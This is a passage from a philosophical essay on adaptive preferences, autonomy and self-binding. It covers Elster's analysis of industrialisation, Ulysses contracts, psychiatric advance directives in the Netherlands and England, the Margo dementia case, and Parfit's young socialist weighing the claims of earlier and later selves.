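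Elster adds an explanation based on sour grapes. Soldiers with little hope of promotion may stop wanting it. Once promotions become frequent, and the army awards them by general rules, soldiers let themselves want promotion again, and those who don't get it are frustrated. The four explanations make different assumptions:

| Explanation | Does it need mistaken beliefs? | Does it need new wants? |
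|---|---|---|
| Excessive hopes | Yes | No |
| Comparison with promoted colleagues | No | No |
| Rational competition | No | No |
| Release from adaptive preferences | No | Yes |

Experiments have given Boudon's model little support. When Berger and Diekmann ran it as a laboratory game, the share of losers stayed the same or rose only slightly as they added prizes, though frustration rose on a broader measure that counted everyone's comparisons, not just the losers'. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli then ran the game online with 2,114 people in the United States (*Does Improved Upward Social Mobility Foster Frustration and Conflict?*, 2024). Winners received $2, losers 55 cents, and people who stayed out $1. In groups of six, the model predicted that 37% would lose with one prize, 67% with two and 17% with five. Instead, the share of losers fell steadily as the number of prizes rose, because too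 many people competed for a single prize and too few competed when there were more.

The losers did resent their position. Participants could pay to destroy part of another player's winnings, and the losers were more hostile than usual towards both the winners and those who had stayed out. But overall hostility in the groups didn't rise as opportunities improved. A single game for a dollar or two can't show much about wants people form over years, so these experiments don't test Elster's explanation.

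### Frustration from false hopes

The rival explanations matter because a utilitarian can treat some kinds of frustration as less important than others. Elster grants that a utilitarian who asks for informed preferences can reasonably ask for well-founded beliefs too, and so disregard misery that comes from irrational hopes. But he thinks a utilitarian can't disregard the frustration of people who simply want more than they used to, because that would mean judging which wants are worth having, which is ruled out under the standard theory.

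In the table, factory workers get a utility of 6 from life in y. If false hopes of getting rich lower their utility by 5, they would have had 11 with accurate expectations, which is more than the villagers' 10. The cardinal utilitarian could then welcome industrialisation and blame the workers' unhappiness on bad forecasting. If false hopes lower their utility by only 2, they would have had 8 with accurate expectations, and he still has to prefer x.

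Elster doubts that anyone could separate the two kinds of frustration so neatly. Drawing on Tocqueville, Merton and Veyne, he suggests that when very few people rise in society, the rest think they have no chance, but once the number passes some threshold, they become almost certain that they will rise too. New wants and false hopes reinforce each other, because people want an improvement more when they think it likely, and wanting it leads them, through wishful thinking, to think it more likely.

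A utilitarian could still reply that people with accurate expectations would not have been frustrated enough to end up worse off. Elster answers that whether we accept a moral theory shouldn't depend on an empirical question like this, and that a modest chance of getting ahead can leave someone acutely dissatisfied even when she knows how modest it is. He admits to "less than perfect confidence" in both answers and says that "there is a gap in my argument".

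The first answer seems better than Elster thinks. A single possible case in which a theory gives the wrong result is enough to show that it is wrong in principle, and well-informed people could surely become both less satisfied and more autonomous. But a possible case isn't evidence of what happened in Britain. If Elster relies on one, he can criticise utilitarianism but can't also conclude that the real Industrial Revolution was worth the losses it caused.

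### Adding up lives in different centuries

The cardinal verdict depends on both rows sharing a common scale, and Elster assumes that they do. If we add 5 to every figure in the later row, life in y scores 11 against the villagers' 10, and industrialisation looks like a gain. A historian would need some way to fix the zero point for people who died long ago.

Another problem is whose welfare we are comparing. Brian Barry, in the London Review of Books, points out that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850. He imagines asking someone in 1850 whether he would rather be himself as he is or be in the situation of Joe Higgins, around 1750. A natural answer would be that Higgins's life looks tough, but would probably have been all right for someone who had grown up as Higgins. Barry can't see why this sort of preference should settle anything. He thinks it more sensible to ask whether Higgins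 was happier, but an ordinal utilitarian can't use the answer.

The Industrial Revolution is quite different from the example of the labourer who moves to the city. The labourer is one man with an earlier and a later self, and he has to live with the result of the move. The factory workers of 1850 were mostly the villagers' descendants. Most of them had never lived in a village, so they can't be said to have changed their minds about village life.

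Barry also notices that if we matched each person in 1750 with a counterpart in 1850, many people in 1850 would be left over. Elster's model has the same number of people in each state. If we treat 10 and 6 as averages, and twice as many people are alive in y, a utilitarian who maximises average welfare still prefers x. One who maximises total welfare prefers y, because it contains 12 units of welfare for every 10 in x. He would approve of industrialisation for a reason unrelated to autonomy.

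It is also unclear how to measure the satisfaction of wants. Suppose a villager has ten equally important wants and satisfies all of them, while a factory worker has thirty and satisfies eighteen. The villager has satisfied 100% of his wants and the worker 60%, which fits the 10 and 6 in the table. The villager also has no unsatisfied wants, while the worker has twelve. But the worker has satisfied eight more wants than the villager. Barry asks why welfare shouldn't consist in having satisfied wants rather than in lacking unsatisfied ones. A utilitarian who counted satisfied wants could prefer y even though people there were more frustrated, and Elster's conflict might never arise.

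This reply faces an objection that Derek Parfit raised in the 1980s. If each satisfied want adds to welfare, we could improve someone's life by getting him addicted to a harmless drug and then supplying it every morning. To reject this conclusion, utilitarians have to say that only some new wants are worth acquiring, and Elster would point out that this is the kind of judgement they hoped to avoid.

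### Whose idea of autonomy?

Critics may suspect that Elster has just sided with the later self, or in this case the later population. Most readers who agree with Engels's remark live in industrial societies and have wants shaped by them. A villager might equally have thought it unworthy of a human being to mind a machine all day in order to buy things her grandmother had never wanted.

Elster recognises the general difficulty of appealing to ethical intuitions. If they vary between cultures, it is hard to see why they should count in a theory of justice meant to apply everywhere. If they don't vary, they may have a biological basis, which he thinks would make them even less relevant. He mentions John Rawls's hope that people with different intuitions might come to agree after enough reflection, but doesn't rely on it. He says only that he can't see how a theory of justice could do without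 intuitions altogether.

A cardinal utilitarian can sharpen the objection. The villagers got a utility of 10 from their lives, but someone with industrial wants would get only 3 from the same lives. If we recoil from life in a pre-industrial village, we may be imagining ourselves there with our own wants, and so reacting to the 3. Elster can reply that he never denied the villagers were content, but objects to how they became so. He then needs evidence that their contentment was adaptive.

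Elster offers a sign that people have been released from adaptation: the best thing they can imagine is no longer among their options. Factory workers in y show this sign because they want z. But so do people with counteradaptive preferences, who want z while living in y and will want something else once they reach z. Elster considers such wants non-autonomous. To tell the two groups apart, we would have to know whether people would be content with z once they had it, and his model doesn't cover the preferences they would have there.

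The workers are also a problem for the condition of autonomy that Elster tried out on the prisoner who wants to be a guard. The condition forbids strict reversals, but if individual rankings match the totals, the villagers prefer x to y and the workers prefer y to x. The condition doesn't tell us which ranking to suspect. Elster could say that only the villagers' is suspect, but to support that we would need to know why they liked their lives. A weaver who despised town goods because he could never afford them had probably adapted, but one who liked setting his own hours and working beside his children had reasons that the factory didn't show to be wrong.

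The later wants may be adaptive as well. Barry suggests, as a typical case, that people in 1850 cared more about knick-knacks and less about poaching than people had a century earlier. People tend to acquire a taste for what they can get and lose their taste for what they can't, and he asks why Elster calls this irrational instead of "non-rational but fortunate". La Fontaine raised a similar doubt in his version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which Elster prints at the start of the sour grapes chapter in his 1983 book. After the fox calls the grapes too green, La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

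Barry thinks that the fox is irrational only if he has deluded himself about the grapes, and that ordinary adaptation needn't involve delusion. He also complains that Elster gives independent weight to autonomy after defining it only as a residual. The complaint seems fair here, because autonomy has to be important enough to justify a loss of 4 units of welfare, and Elster says very little about what it is.

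Colburn's account of covert influence would give Elster a firmer test of autonomy. By that test, a villager's scorn for town goods is not autonomous if he couldn't keep it up once he knew that it came from being unable to afford them. A factory worker's desire for a parlour clock could also fail, if he wants one because the neighbours have one but tells himself that he needs to know the time. The test doesn't automatically favour later wants, so judging by autonomy need not mean judging by the later population's tastes. But we would have to apply it to each person's wants, and we couldn't assume that people in general were more autonomous in 1850 than in 1750.

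A utilitarian can also argue that release from adaptation is good for its consequences. Dissatisfied workers form unions, move to better jobs and demand schools, and their grandchildren benefit. If z eventually gave people a utility of 12, a single generation in y would lose 4 compared with the villagers, and each generation in z would gain 2. Two generations in z would make up the loss, and every later one would be a net gain. But in the table z gives only 9, so there are no gains. Elster's objection then applies in full, because the utilitarian has to say that people should have stayed in x permanently, however little they were able to want there.

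### Looking at how wants arose

At the end of the essay, Elster objects more generally that utilitarians take people's wants as given, except perhaps for requiring them to learn about the alternatives. He recommends a "backward-looking" approach, which asks how people came to have their wants. He models this on theories like Nozick's, in which we can't tell from who owns what today whether a distribution of property is just, because that depends on the transfers that led to it. Similarly, Elster thinks two societies could have identical wants and satisfy them equally well, and one might still be more defensible because its members had not simply resigned themselves to what they could get.

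Elster thinks Sen's appeal to meta-preferences may help correct given wants in some cases but won't solve the problem in general. Jürgen Habermas wanted citizens to revise their wants in public discussion until they all agreed. Elster objects that society has to make decisions in the meantime, and that psychologists have found that people in a minority sometimes go along with the majority just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing. So even if everyone agreed, we would still have to examine how they had reached agreement.

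We could also base decisions on a record of people's past preferences. Someone whose wants had changed every time her options did would probably be adapting to them. Elster considers this method crude, because the same person may adapt at one time and not at another. He concludes that "ethics needs history", since we can't always tell from the preferences themselves where they came from.

Parish registers and wage books record when villagers died and what they earned during the Industrial Revolution, but few villagers wrote down what they wanted or why. Historians might learn something about this from how quickly people took up new goods. If villagers who had always scorned tea and printed cotton began buying them as soon as prices fell, their scorn was probably sour grapes. If they could afford these goods for years and still didn't want them, Elster would have less reason to say that industrialisation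 freed them from anything.

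## Ulysses and the patient who consents in advance

Ulysses could leave instructions about his future wants because he knew what they would be, whereas nobody in 1750 could have known the wants of 1850. The goddess Circe had warned him that men who heard the Sirens sing went to them and died. So, in book 12 of the *Odyssey*, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the mast, where he can listen but can't move. He tells them to tie him tighter if he asks for release. When the singing starts, he does ask, and they follow his instructions.

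Elster made this story his model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. On his account, a person binds himself when he does one thing now to make himself more likely to do another later. The binding has to work through something outside his own mind, such as a rope or another person, so a firm resolution doesn't count. It also has to be easier than resisting the temptation later would be. Verbeek (2007) connects this with Elster's view of preference, on which a person prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when offered both. If so, a Ulysses who prefers the Sirens will go to them if he can, whatever he resolved earlier, so he can stay away only by making it impossible to go.

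Elster returned to the subject two decades later in *Ulysses Unbound*. Its first chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), separates people's reasons for binding themselves from the means they use. They may want protection from a passion, from a change of preference, or from their own inconsistency over time. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or avoid finding out that it exists. For instance, Pollak's smoker could give a friend £500 to keep if she ever saw him with a cigarette.

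### What gives the earlier self authority

Ulysses has a better claim to bind his later self than most people would, because he foresaw the disagreement and gave orders for it. The farm labourer had no view about what should happen if he came to like the city. Ulysses's change of preference is also brief. He will want to join the Sirens only while he can hear them, but giving in would kill him. Once the ship is out of earshot, he will agree with his earlier self again and be glad he was tied up.

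Ulysses's later approval of the rope should be treated with care, since Paul's lobotomy patients also approve of their operations. But his gratitude is better evidence than theirs, because the operation changed them, whereas he still judges by the standards he had before the song. It would be weaker evidence if the Sirens kept their visitors alive and blissful for good. Ulysses would then be glad whether he sailed past or jumped, so later approval would no longer favour the rope.

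Foresight, brevity and later approval together are still not enough to justify holding someone to an earlier choice. In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski published a small study of women's wishes about pain relief in childbirth. A month before the birth they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia, during active labour they tended to want it, and a month afterwards they again preferred to avoid it. The change was foreseeable and lasted hours, and the women later returned to their original preference. Yet if a woman asks for an epidural during labour, few people think the anaesthetist should ignore her because her birth plan rules one out. Her pain is a good reason to want one, and she understands what she is asking for. Ulysses, by contrast, has acquired no good reason to go to the Sirens, and their song has taken away his ability to weigh the reasons he had.

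So the self in the middle must be unable to judge properly; a change of mind is not enough. Two recent articles in medical ethics make this distinction. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* rejects a "Ulysses contract" for people who receive animal organs and must then comply with infection controls. They may come to resent the controls, but nobody expects them to become temporarily irrational. *Consent in flux* considers someone who agreed in advance to the removal of a brain implant and, having lived with it, competently wants to keep it. Her new preference deserves substantial weight, and nobody should presume she is less autonomous just because she has changed her mind.

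### Are the crew paternalists?

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Spinoza's answer, which Elster quotes in the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), is that the crew obeyed Ulysses by refusing to untie him, and that he had the good sense to thank them afterwards. Ulysses had given them two conflicting orders, but in the first he had told them to disregard the second.

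Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires that the person has not consented. Ulysses consented in the morning to being tied up, but at noon he objects. If only present consent counts, the crew are paternalists, though of the soft kind, since he is in no state to choose. If his earlier consent still counts when he resists, they are his agents. The second description seems better because it distinguishes this case from one in which Ulysses gave no orders and the crew tied him up because they had heard about the Sirens themselves. That would also have saved his life, and might have been right, but the crew rather than Ulysses would have judged what was good for him.

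An agent and a paternalist behave differently when they disagree with an instruction. A cautious crew might think that Ulysses should have wax in his ears like everyone else. As his agents, they would still leave his ears open. If they blocked them, they would be overruling him for his own good, even though they could cite his own fear of the Sirens. Doctors do something similar if they enforce only the parts of a patient's instructions that they would have chosen anyway.

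Following someone's instructions may not help him. Ulysses, tied to the mast, might see a reef ahead and struggle to warn the helmsman, but the crew, with wax in their ears, would assume the song was making him struggle. Anyone who binds himself makes others less likely to listen to him when he is right.

### Patients who ask to be overruled

Some people with severe mental illness want to do what Ulysses did. In a self-binding directive, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* defines it, they consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment during a future crisis, and they can't revoke this consent in the circumstances for which they wrote it. Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, describe a man with bipolar disorder. Lithium has worked for him, while other drugs had intolerable side effects.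 Unlike Ulysses, who relied on Circe's warning about the Sirens' song, he knows from experience that he tends to refuse all medication when manic. He therefore asks for lithium at the first signs of mania and, if he refuses it, for admission to hospital before he becomes a danger to anyone.

In later work Elster pointed to a Norwegian law that lets people commit themselves irrevocably to three weeks of treatment in a mental institution. The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had expressed wariness about such agreements in her 1982 article *Ulysses and the Psychiatrist*. Such agreements matter most when the patient doesn't yet meet the ordinary legal conditions for detention, since otherwise the authorities could detain him without one. Enforcing the agreement then means locking up an objecting person whom the state would have to leave alone if he had never signed.

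This makes it hard to decide when the directive should take effect. If it takes effect only when the man can no longer make decisions, it may come too late to prevent the harm he fears. If it takes effect at the first signs of mania, he may still be competent, and then his refusal looks more like the request of the woman in labour. Washington State leaves the choice to the patient. Gloeckler and colleagues report that people there can even choose to have their directive take effect without any finding that they have lost capacity.

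### A survey of people with bipolar disorder

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied what potential users think of these directives. In autumn 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent an online questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. One question asked whether it was a good idea for a person to have their care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 10% said probably or definitely no, and nearly all the rest were neutral.

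The researchers analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said illness distorts their thinking. One, who already had such an arrangement, wrote that "It gives back the power to me." Of the 65 opponents, 26 thought that what a person thinks while ill can still be valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Many people on both sides worried about practical matters, such as a plan going out of date.

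The 77% figure probably overstates support among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 6% of the mailing list responded, even counting carers, and the question began by telling them that some people think the statements are a good idea. It also asked about care plans of any kind, which might refuse treatment as well as request it. But the supporters don't seem to have been naive about force. Among those who explained their answers, 36% of supporters had experienced detention under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents.

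It is harder to tell from the survey which self should have authority. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so their views are like those of Ulysses before or after the song, rather than during it. A poll of people in manic episodes might find the opposite. Supporters would say that such a poll should be ignored, but that assumes the well self should decide, which is the question at issue. One opponent enjoys being manic, feels productive, and fears only the depression, but expects psychiatrists to press for treatment of both. That is a considered view about mania, not a symptom of it. A directive that covered only depression would suit this person, provided that doctors were willing to honour its limits.

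A psychiatrist also cannot count on patients being thankful afterwards, as Ulysses was to his crew. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients, though not all, later thought their involuntary treatment was justified.

### The law in the Netherlands and in England and Wales

The Netherlands is one of the few countries that enforce self-binding directives. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, date the first provisions to 2008. The original statute, in Staatsblad (2006), allowed a competent person of sixteen or over to bind themselves to admission and treatment even if their disorder posed no danger, the possibility that troubled Dresser. Under the law that replaced it in 2020, a judge must find both that the general conditions for compulsory care apply, including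 a considerable risk of harm, and that the circumstances the patient described have arisen. The patient therefore seems to gain more control over how the state treats him than over whether it may treat him at all.

Gloeckler and colleagues list the safeguards. An independent expert must certify that the patient is competent when he makes the directive. The patient must state when it should take effect and how long it remains valid, and he can withdraw it only in writing.

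Few people use it. According to the Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, which accompanied a draft bill in 2025, the law doesn't fully set out the procedure, so staff apply for an ordinary court order to be safe. The bill would set out a faster procedure. It would also let doctors begin the treatment named in the directive while waiting for the judge's decision, which should take no more than three working days. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, like the law's idea that coercion can restore a patient's autonomy, but find that the paperwork takes time away from care. *A4 Verwarde personen* (2026), a paper in the Dutch official publications, calls for a simpler system.

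England and Wales have chosen something weaker. The Mental Health Act 2025, explained in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025*, received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025. Its section 44, *Help and information for patients*, introduces "advance choice documents", in which a competent person can record decisions, wishes or feelings about admission and treatment for a time when she has lost the capacity to decide. Health authorities must arrange information and help for people who might want to write one. According to NHS Providers, clinicians must "have regard" to the document and give a reason if they don't follow it. A woman could write that she wants to go to hospital as soon as she stops sleeping, but nothing in section 44 allows anyone to detain her because she wrote it. Most of the Act is not yet in force. Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health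 Act 2025* expects no substantial changes before 2027, and until then staff must follow the 1983 Act.

In Germany, a valid advance refusal of psychiatric treatment binds doctors even when the patient is in hospital against her will, but no provision lets her bind herself to accept treatment. The Dutch directive instead enforces earlier consent over a later refusal. If the earlier self's instructions should prevail, as they did for Ulysses, both kinds of directive should be enforced. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning but also wants to abolish involuntary treatment, so it has no obvious answer for someone who plans in advance to receive treatment against her will.

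### Binding oneself and binding others

Signing a directive is self-binding only if the patient herself decides to sign. If relatives or doctors press her into it, they are the ones binding her. One opponent of directives in the bipolar survey had a "very controlling" family and was afraid of what might happen.

Elster came to think that he had made a mistake of this kind about politics. In 1979 he suggested that an electorate protects itself from its own impulsiveness by electing representatives it can't recall before the next election. In *My Most Regretted Statements*, Elster (2017) regrets this suggestion because no electorate ever did anything of the kind. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had corrected him: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster suspects that the analogy between a person and a group misled him, or that he was tempted to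 find a purpose behind any useful arrangement.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) gave up the view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he calls Seip's remark too stark but closer to the truth, and observes that Ulysses bound himself to the mast but "also put wax in the ears of the rowers". Ulysses chose to hear the song himself and decided for the rowers that they would not.

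Suppose a hundred villagers vote on whether to close the pub at ten, and sixty are in favour because they don't trust themselves after that hour. The sixty have bound themselves, but the other forty must go home early because their neighbours wanted them to. If the sixty say this is for the forty's own good, they are being paternalistic. It would be misleading to say the village has tied itself to the mast. In fifty years the rule may bind only people who never voted on it. They won't be recovering from a temporary change of mind, because they will have no earlier preference for the rule to return to.

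### Margo

A person can also face a future in which she never recovers. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom he called Margo. She said she was reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. She painted the same picture again and again and loved peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

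The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) discussed Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He imagines that years earlier, when she was fully competent, Margo signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

| | Before | During | Afterwards |
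|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Wants to sail past the Sirens | Wants to join them | Is glad he sailed past |
| Man with bipolar disorder | Wants lithium if he becomes manic | Refuses it | Recovers, and may be glad of the treatment |
| Margo | Wants no life-saving treatment if she has dementia | Enjoys her days | Does not recover |

Dworkin thinks that Margo has a right to have her document followed. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which are interests in making a success of one's life by one's own convictions about what matters. Margo still has experiential interests, and the sandwiches satisfy them. But she may have thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil her life as a whole, and she still has a critical interest in avoiding that even after she forgets it. Dworkin defines autonomy as the ability to shape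 a life according to one's own character. Margo no longer has this ability, so her present wishes can't cancel the earlier decision. He admits that there may be other good reasons to give her the antibiotics, but insists that doing so would violate her autonomy.

Dresser replied in a 1995 article on Dworkin's theory and the policy it would lead to. She doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about the overall shape of their lives, since many take things as they come. People who sign such documents may also know little about dementia, and once they have it they can't correct their mistakes. Above all, Margo now enjoys her life, and withholding antibiotics would end it for the sake of a view she no longer holds or understands. Dresser also drew on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, which suggests that if few memories and aims connect two stages of a life, the earlier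 stage may have little authority over the later one. The competent Margo would then, like the sixty villagers, be making a rule for somebody else.

Even if we don't go that far, Margo's document is weaker than the bipolar man's directive, because he has been manic and knows what he is like, while she has never had dementia. He will also be able to say afterwards whether the doctors did right. Dworkin's argument doesn't need later approval, because it rests on Margo's authority over her life as a whole, but her document may have depended on a forecast. If she refused treatment because she expected to be frightened and miserable, she was wrong, and her own reasons now favour the antibiotics. If she wrote that she would rather die than be cheerful and unable to follow a story, her cheerfulness doesn't undermine her refusal. In that case Dworkin and Dresser really do disagree, and rankings alone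 can't settle the matter, just as they couldn't for the woman with the two towns.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that the choice between enjoyment and lost autonomy is too simple for many patients. Someone who can no longer plan her affairs may still have values, for instance if she takes pride in helping other people and would be ashamed to stop. A carer who respects these values is respecting more than the patient's tastes.

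The Dutch government says the law containing self-binding directives is meant for people who can recover to some degree, and Dwang in de zorg's *What is the Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act?* confirms that people with dementia come under a different Act. But the Netherlands does allow people to request euthanasia in writing in case they later develop dementia. In 2020 its Supreme Court held that a doctor may act on such a request when the patient can no longer express her will, provided, among other things, that she is suffering unbearably. Margo, as Firlik described her, would not meet that condition.

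## The young idealist who expects to grow conservative

Dementia changed what Margo enjoyed and also took away her ability to judge her life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a man who loses only his political ideals. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. If he loses his ideals, she is to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". She promises, but by middle age he has grown conservative, and he asks her to revoke the document.

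The older man has only come to care about other things, so the usual reasons for discounting one of the selves don't apply. He isn't ill or drunk, he knows as much about peasants as he ever did, and nobody has narrowed his options.

Normally, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. Ulysses was an exception because the song impaired his judgement, but the Russian's judgement is unimpaired. His wife can refuse him only if she thinks that he is, in some sense, not the man she made her promise to.

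Parfit thinks she could sincerely believe this. Dresser used Parfit's view of personal identity to question the authority of Margo's earlier self. Parfit had already applied that view to past commitments in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973): they may bind less as the connections between two stages of a life weaken. The wife loved and married the young socialist, and she feels bound to him much as people feel bound to the dead.

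Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning undermines the document too. If a self can commit only itself, the young man has no right to sign away land that a later self will inherit. His wife has also lived through those twenty years, so she may be a later self of the woman who promised, and no longer bound. Beck also argues that if the husband's change is like a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife. If the change is only partial, she keeps some of her obligation, but he keeps some of his power to release her, and it is unclear which is stronger.

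Beck's point about the land seems right, though it depends on the young man not having inherited yet. If he had, he could have given the fields away immediately, and his later self would have started out poorer.

### Acting on the ideals one has now

Parfit's argument for the present self uses an example from Thomas Nagel. A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If prudence means weighing all his present and future desires equally, he should think twice before signing a radical petition, since it might embarrass the respectable man he will become.

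That sort of prudence is sensible about tastes. Someone who expects to hate camping by fifty can reasonably save up for hotels. But an ideal is a view about what is worth wanting, and Parfit thinks it is irrational to give what one believes to be worthless the same weight as what one believes to be justified.

Parfit argues that the young man has no special reason to defer to his older self as the wiser of the two. If he thought a particular later view would be better justified, he would in effect hold it already, and if he expects the change to be a corruption, he has no reason to defer to it. Parfit takes seriously the worry that it is arrogant to trust one's present opinions. But a young man who shares this worry has no reason to consult only his own later self. He should give equal weight to the ideals of everyone he considers as likely to be right as he is, including other people's fathers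 who were conservative all along.

This is a strong argument about what the young man should do, but it is less useful for judging how well his life went, because the older man can use it too. At fifty he has the same reason to act on his conservative views as he had at twenty-five to act on his socialist ones, and the only difference is that the young man could sign the document first.

### The man who has to live without the land

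The older self's best claim is that he will have to live, perhaps for thirty years, with a decision he can't reverse. Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, object similarly to the "dictatorship of the present", their name for economists' usual practice of judging a plan by the person's preferences at its start. Economists accept that people care less about pleasures in the distant future. Caplin and Leahy add that people also care less about pleasures in the past. Few thirty-year-olds care more about an apple they ate at three than about one they could eat today. So each self favours its own time, and people come to regret how much they consumed earlier. Caplin and Leahy conclude that a planner who gives any weight to the later selves will want more saving than the present self does.

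They hope to avoid the charge of paternalism by counting only people's own preferences, at various dates. That addresses the suspicion that the planner is covertly imposing his own values, but it won't satisfy a thirty-year-old woman whom the government has made to save more than she wants. Their argument is also about the timing of consumption, where treating the selves alike is most plausible. It doesn't show that a socialist should treat his socialism as a mere taste, like a liking for apples.

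The older man might point out that he would be glad to have kept the land. Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds two faults in this kind of reasoning. It leaves out what the person wants now, and it can compare the wrong things. Suppose a reader must choose between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and will get caught up in whichever she reads. If she reads the bleak one, she will rate that choice 3 and the cheerful one 2. If she reads the cheerful one, she will rate that choice 9 and the bleak one 5. She would be glad of either choice, but she has good reason to prefer a 9 to a 3. The second fault doesn't affect the Russian, who will grow conservative whatever he signs, but the first does.

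### Desires a person used to have

Someone who wants to treat all of a person's selves alike has to decide how much the past ones count. Parfit imagines a man who gives money for fifty years to preserve Venice, because he wants the city to survive and wants to be one of its saviours. Then, with only a few years left to live, he develops a new passion and stops caring about Venice. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his fifty years of caring may outweigh everything he will want from now on. Cancelling his payments would then be bad for him, even though he will never again want to make them.

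Some past desires are easy to set aside. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she still feels like it by then. But the donor wanted Venice saved whether or not he went on caring about it. It also seems reasonable to ignore a desire that a person gave up after deciding its object wasn't worth wanting. The conservative landowner could say he gave up socialism for this reason.

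That still leaves desires that just fade. From the age of seven to twenty-four, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later came to prefer another career. Later he thought poetry as worthwhile as ever but had no wish to write any. Most people would say he then had no strong reason to start, despite his earlier desire. If they are right, it matters when a person has a desire, and anyone who accepts that needs a new explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones.

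Pettigrew thinks past desires sometimes count, because we can owe something to our past selves. He imagines Blandine, who gave up time with her friends to practise music and worked hard at school so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music. Now she wants to study physics, and her schoolwork has won her a university place. Pettigrew compares her with a student whose late grandmother made great sacrifices for her education. The student could reasonably give some weight to her grandmother's hopes, so he thinks Blandine may give some weight to those of her earlier selves. He argues that such sacrifices can even create an obligation.

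The obvious reply is that Blandine changed her mind, while the grandmother never did. Pettigrew answers that if we think of Blandine as a group of selves, the earlier ones never changed their minds either, but ceased to exist with their values intact. This answer depends on taking the idea of a group quite literally. Otherwise, her hard work looks more like an investment that turned out to have another use.

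### Agreement, weights and compensation

If both selves count, we need a way to combine their views. Suppose the Russian has four options, and these numbers show how well each would satisfy the two selves, on a common cardinal scale:

| | Young socialist | Older conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Give away all the land | 10 | 1 |
| Give away the fields, keep the house | 7 | 5 |
| Keep everything | 2 | 9 |
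| Leave everything to a dishonest steward | 1 | 3 |

The least demanding rule is that the earlier and later selves must agree. Cooter (1998), in *Models of Morality in Law and Economics*, applies it to people who deliberately change their own preferences. He defines a "Pareto self-improvement" as a change of preferences that makes available an option that is better by both the old preferences and the new ones. For example, an unreliable worker who learns to be reliable may earn so much more that he is better off even by his old, easy-going standards. He doesn't have to decide whether reliability is good in itself. This rule requires both selves to prefer the result, whereas in an improvement sequence he would only need to approve of each step when he took it.

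But Cooter requires only that the better option become available, not that the person take it. Suppose a woman who loves leisure acquires a work ethic, and her employer now pays her enough that she could work only three days a week. Her old self would have been delighted to do that, but she now works six. Cooter notices this gap and leaves it for later refinement.

For the Russian, the agreement rule eliminates the steward, since both selves would rather keep everything and manage it honestly, or keep only the house. But the rule can't rank the first three options in the table, because each is worse for the young man and better for the older man than the one before it. Cooter accepts that choosing among options like these takes "a deep ethical theory".

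Pettigrew's rule of weighted averaging always gives an answer once someone has chosen the weights. If the young man's weight is w, the older man's is 1 − w. Giving everything away scores 10w + (1 − w), or 1 + 9w. Keeping just the house scores 5 + 2w, and keeping everything scores 9 − 7w.

| Young man's share | Give away all | Keep the house | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 3¼ | 5½ | 7¼ |
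| ½ | 5½ | 6 | 5½ |
| ¾ | 7¾ | 6½ | 3¾ |

If his younger and older selves get equal weight, he should give away the fields and keep the house. If the younger self gets more than four-sevenths of the weight, he should give everything away, and if it gets less than four-ninths, he should keep everything. Equal weighting ignores how long each self lasts, so it may be less fair than it looks. If he will be a socialist for ten years and a conservative for thirty, counting each year equally gives the younger self a quarter of the weight, so he should keep everything. The answer also changes if we have measured the older self's satisfactions at half their true size, because doubling them makes it best to keep everything even with equal weights.

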